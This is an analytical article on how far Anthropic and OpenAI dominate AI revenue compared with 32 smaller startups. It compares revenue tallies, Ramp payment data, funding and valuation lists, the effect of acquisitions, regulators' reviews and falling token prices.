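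Many of the startups are also customers of Anthropic and OpenAI. In a market for access to models, Perplexity is mainly a buyer, so its revenue shouldn't be listed alongside its suppliers' revenue. When such a startup sells more, its supplier's revenue rises too, so the two leaders can grow without taking any customers from the startups. The main concern in competition law is that a supplier will cut off or overcharge a buyer it competes with, and a market-share table can't show whether that is happening.

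The figures are more informative about general-purpose models, where Anthropic and OpenAI compete directly and few companies can afford to join them. The Decoder reports that the two burn through more than $30 billion a year, mostly on training. That is more than three times the combined annualized revenue of the other 32 startups in May. SpaceX and Google can spend on that scale, but a startup the size of Cohere can't.

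### Adding the missing sellers

The May count excluded Microsoft, Google, Salesforce and ServiceNow, which sell AI products, because they are public companies. Chinese model makers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek don't appear in any public summary of the count. Including sellers like these would lower the share of every company already counted.

The only usable figure is Microsoft's $6 billion or more from its Copilot products. MediaPost gives only "billions of dollars a year" for a dozen large business software companies. The other amounts in this table are guesses to show how the shares would change.

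| Sellers counted | Total | Two leaders | Other 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 34 startups | $80 billion | 89% | 11% |
| Adding $6 billion for Microsoft's Copilot | $86 billion | 83% | 10% |
| Adding $4 billion for AI features in business software | $90 billion | 79% | 10% |
| Adding $10 billion for Google and Chinese model makers | $100 billion | 71% | 9% |

Including Google and Microsoft lowers Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share by 18 percentage points and the other 32 startups' share by two, but each share shrinks by a fifth. Anthropic and OpenAI still earn about $8 for every $1 the 32 earn. Leaving out Google and Microsoft therefore overstates the two leaders' position in AI as a whole, but it doesn't understate the smaller startups' share.

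Some of the added revenue would again be counted twice. MediaPost says the business software companies are major customers of Anthropic and OpenAI, both for their own use and for the products they sell. Microsoft, however, uses OpenAI's models in Copilot for free.

The missing sellers would have needed about $40 billion in annualized AI revenue in May to bring the total to about $120 billion, the level above which the leaders' own contribution to the HHI falls below 1,800.

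That is plausible. In late August, You and Bye cited an estimate by Exponential View, a technology research firm, that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year. They put the leaders' combined revenue at $105 billion, or about 53% of that. Anthropic's $65 billion would be 32.5% of the market and OpenAI's $40 billion would be 20%, which together add about 1,460 points to the HHI. The market would pass 1,800 only if the remaining sellers added about 340 more, for example if one of them had 18% or 19%. So whether the AI market counts as highly concentrated depends on which companies are included.

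The $200 billion is a rough figure, and You and Bye don't break it down by seller. It may include products that don't compete with Claude or ChatGPT, in which case it understates the leaders' position.

Broader definitions of the AI market soon stop being useful for measuring concentration because they group together products that don't compete. S&P Global (2026) expects listed companies' "AI-exposed" revenue to reach $1.354 trillion in 2026, up from $468 billion in 2023. The ten largest companies account for most of the growth, and Nvidia accounts for much of the recent increase in the forecast. The 34 startups' $80 billion equals about 6% of the 2026 total, but that total includes Nvidia's data center chips, which aren't a substitute for a Perplexity subscription.

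### What businesses pay for

Payment records avoid some of these problems because they record what buyers spend. Ramp (2026), a payment card company, tracks AI spending by more than 85,000 US businesses. In the week to 23 October, Anthropic received 60.5% of their spending on tokens, OpenAI 35.1%, xAI 2.2%, Google 1.9% and Cursor 0.1%.

The leaders' combined share of 95.6% is higher than in the May analysis, even though Ramp includes Google. The main reason is probably that Ramp's measure covers tokens, which model makers sell to businesses, while most of the 32 startups charge for subscriptions, minutes of calls or finished work. Cursor's 0.1% share is therefore a very poor guide to its size.

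The token figures also come only from businesses that use Ramp's tool for managing their token bills. Ramp cautions that they don't represent all the AI spending it handles, but says the results point in the same direction. Individual shares can change quickly. Anthropic gained 9.2 percentage points in four weeks and OpenAI lost 9.0, so their combined share barely moved.

Ramp separately counts how many businesses pay each company. In September, 43.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, while 0.3% paid DeepSeek and 0.2% paid Mistral. The Decoder notes that this measure doesn't account for how much each business spends and that Ramp's customers are heavily American. It also excludes people who use free tools or personal accounts at work, and consumers, who matter a lot to OpenAI, Suno and Midjourney.

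Many businesses pay both leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI. Only 55.9% of Ramp's businesses paid for any AI in September, so at least 28.5% must have paid both. *Anthropic's breakout month*, by Ramp's lead economist Ara Kharazian, put the share paying both at 16% early in 2026, up from 8% a year before. Kharazian suggested that different teams may prefer different models, or that companies may be trying out a second supplier before choosing one. The continued increase fits the first explanation better so far. A business that already has accounts with both can easily move work between them, which gives it more bargaining power than the leaders' 95.6% share suggests.

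Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that 1% of businesses supply 80% of Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue in Ramp's data. These are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The median company in the top 1% spends about $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median company that pays for AI spends $16.32. Anthropic and OpenAI's share therefore mainly reflects the choices of at most a few thousand businesses that spend heavily, and much less those of a typical business.

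The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software* reports that customers of Zip, which sells software for managing company purchases, devoted 8% of their spending to AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Cursor and Sierra. That figure combines the two leaders with smaller startups, so it doesn't show how the money divides between them. It is useful mainly as a measure of how much of companies' spending goes to AI. Ramp's nearest equivalent is 5.8% of business spending, excluding payroll, in September. Most of what companies buy still isn't AI, and a startup such as Sierra may compete as much with a call center or an older software product as with OpenAI.

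### What investors pay for

Funding is also concentrated. MarketScale's *AI startups collectively raised $305.6 billion* cites figures from Forbes' AI 50, a list of private AI companies published in April 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had raised $242.6 billion, about 79% of the total. The other 48 companies had raised $63 billion, an average of $1.3 billion each.

The smaller companies' 21% share of funding is almost twice the 32 startups' 11% share of revenue. The two lists contain different companies, and Forbes' editors choose companies partly for their promise. Some of their choices, such as Physical Intelligence, which trains models for robots, have raised a lot of money before selling much. Funding also adds up over a company's life, whereas annualized revenue reflects a recent month.

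Bessemer Venture Partners and Newcomer's *The AI 100* (2026) ranks private companies by revenue, valuation, market share and less measurable qualities such as culture. It puts the companies' combined valuation at about $3.5 trillion. Anthropic accounts for $965 billion and OpenAI for $852 billion, together 52% of the total.

That lower share comes partly from a much wider definition of an AI company. The list includes the payments company Stripe, the self-driving taxi company Waymo, the weapons maker Anduril, the data company Databricks and Ramp itself. Without those five, which are together worth $625 billion, the leaders' share would be about 63%. Anthropic's $965 billion valuation is also out of date, because it predates the company's stock market listing. By early December, its share price implied a value of about $2 trillion.

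| Measure | Who or what is counted | Leaders' share | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Information, May 2026 | Revenue of 34 startups | 89% | No public companies |
| Ramp, October 2026 | US businesses' token spending | 95.6% | Misses most subscriptions |
| Exponential View and You and Bye, August 2026 | All generative AI revenue | About 53% | Rough total |
| Forbes, April 2026 | Funding raised by 50 private companies | 79% | Measures investment rather than sales |
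| Bessemer Venture Partners and Newcomer, November 2026 | Valuations of 100 private companies | 52% | Includes payments, taxis and weapons |

The highest share comes from Ramp's data, which has the narrowest scope: which model makers businesses buy tokens from. The two lowest shares come from the widest samples. None of these figures measures the 32 startups' share of a properly defined market.

### The share after May

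No later total from The Information appears in open sources, so the share after May has to be estimated. Figures are available for the two leaders and the four confirmed startups. For the remaining 28, the table assumes revenue kept growing by about 25% every six months.

| Annualized revenue | May 2026 | August–September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | $71.2 billion | $105 billion | $117 billion |
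| Cursor | $2.7 billion | $4.6 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Cognition, Perplexity and ElevenLabs | $1.5 billion | $2.4 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Remaining 28, estimated | $4.6 billion | $5.2 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Share of the 32 | 11% | About 10% | About 10% |

The 32 startups probably kept roughly the same share, or lost a little. The November column is the least reliable because it reuses Cursor's pace from late summer and Anthropic's from the third quarter. If Anthropic had grown to $80 billion by then, the 32 would have had about 9%. Cursor's May figure may also be too low, which would make the share look steadier than it was.

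Cognition, Perplexity and ElevenLabs grew faster than the group as a whole. Their combined revenue roughly doubled in six months, while the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI grew by about 64%. But the three still have less than 3% of total revenue.

The leaders have been growing more slowly since the summer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue hadn't changed in two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections.

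Anthropic's growth has slowed too. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, to $11.6 billion. That means it added more than $5.8 billion that quarter, compared with about $5.2 billion in the third. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) links the slowdown to the heaviest spenders in Ramp's data, whose spending peaked in July. Their spending recovered in October, but total token spending that month rose only 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. If the slowdown continues and Cognition and Perplexity keep growing as they have, the 32 startups could start to gain share.

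### How acquisitions change the count

Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share depends on who owns the other companies. SpaceX, a public company, has bought Cursor, so The Information's rule would now take Cursor off the list. Without Cursor's $2.7 billion, the two leaders' share in May would have been about 92%.

If Anthropic had bought Cursor instead, the leaders' share would also have risen to about 92%, because the $2.7 billion would have counted toward their total. But the effect on competition would have been very different, since Anthropic would have removed one of its main rivals in coding, while SpaceX gave that rival more computing power. If Cognition had been the buyer, the leaders' share would have stayed at 89%, even though two competing coding startups would have become one.

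Anthropic's stock market listing has a larger effect. In the November estimates, the other startups have about 10% with all 34 companies included and about 7% without Cursor. Also removing Anthropic, because it is a public company, leaves OpenAI with 85% and the other startups with 15%. A reader who compared that 15% with May's 11% might think the smaller companies had gained share, when the increase came from removing companies from the list.

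Forbes' funding figures have the same problem. MarketScale notes that xAI dropped off the AI 50 after SpaceX bought it, so the money xAI had raised no longer counted toward the total.

An acquisition can still affect what customers buy later. Kharazian reports that 6.3% of Ramp's businesses paid SpaceX's AI division in October, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. He expects it to make the contest between Anthropic and OpenAI a three-way one and to put pressure on their prices. The Information doesn't count SpaceX because it is a public company, so any sales it took from Anthropic and OpenAI would reduce their published share only slightly. For example, if they had lost $10 billion of their $71.2 billion in May to SpaceX, their share would have fallen from 89% to about 87%.

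### Regulators and economists

Two of the main official reviews of model makers since 2025 concern their ties to cloud companies. In January 2025, FTC staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it harder for the model makers to change cloud suppliers and could limit other developers' access to computing power and skilled staff. That March, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI didn't qualify for a merger investigation because Microsoft hadn't taken control of the company.

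Neither review focused on how model makers treat the application startups they supply. The European Union is also rewriting its merger guidelines and is due to finish by the end of 2026, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*. The changes aren't specific to AI.

Economists have focused more on prices. A company with market power can usually raise its prices without losing many customers, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices have fallen. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, the average price that businesses paid per million tokens fell 41%, from a March peak of $1.15 to $0.68. In late October the average for Anthropic and OpenAI was $0.56.

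Part of that drop comes from customers choosing cheaper models. Kharazian told Fortune (2026) that customers were doing this and that the labs had also been forced to cut prices. But in October the leaders' most advanced models accounted for 69.5% of spending, slightly more than the month before, so customers haven't simply abandoned the expensive ones.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, reportedly thinks that businesses respond to small price changes by using less AI or switching to cheap open-source models. Goldman Sachs found that total demand for tokens had grown about 18-fold since December 2025, but that demand for the most profitable advanced models had grown only half as fast. Both suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI have less control over prices than their 89% share implies.

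There is also evidence that few customers have left. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that interest in Chinese models hadn't visibly reduced the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic, and suggested this was why the American companies hadn't yet made broad price cuts. They have since made large cuts, so the threat of losing customers may have been enough to bring prices down.

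In May 2026, Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* gave another reason to doubt that Anthropic's lead would last. Anthropic earns more when customers use more tokens and more expensive models, so a customer trying to save money has a reason to consider other providers. The same is true of OpenAI. This gives an opportunity to application startups that can send each task to the cheapest suitable model.

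Cheaper models also make it easier for businesses to do without those startups. Kharazian found that customer support teams' share of the AI spending he could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. He thinks these teams may be running their own chatbots on the models they pay for. If so, some companies are building for themselves what Sierra sells, and paying the model makers directly instead of through a startup.
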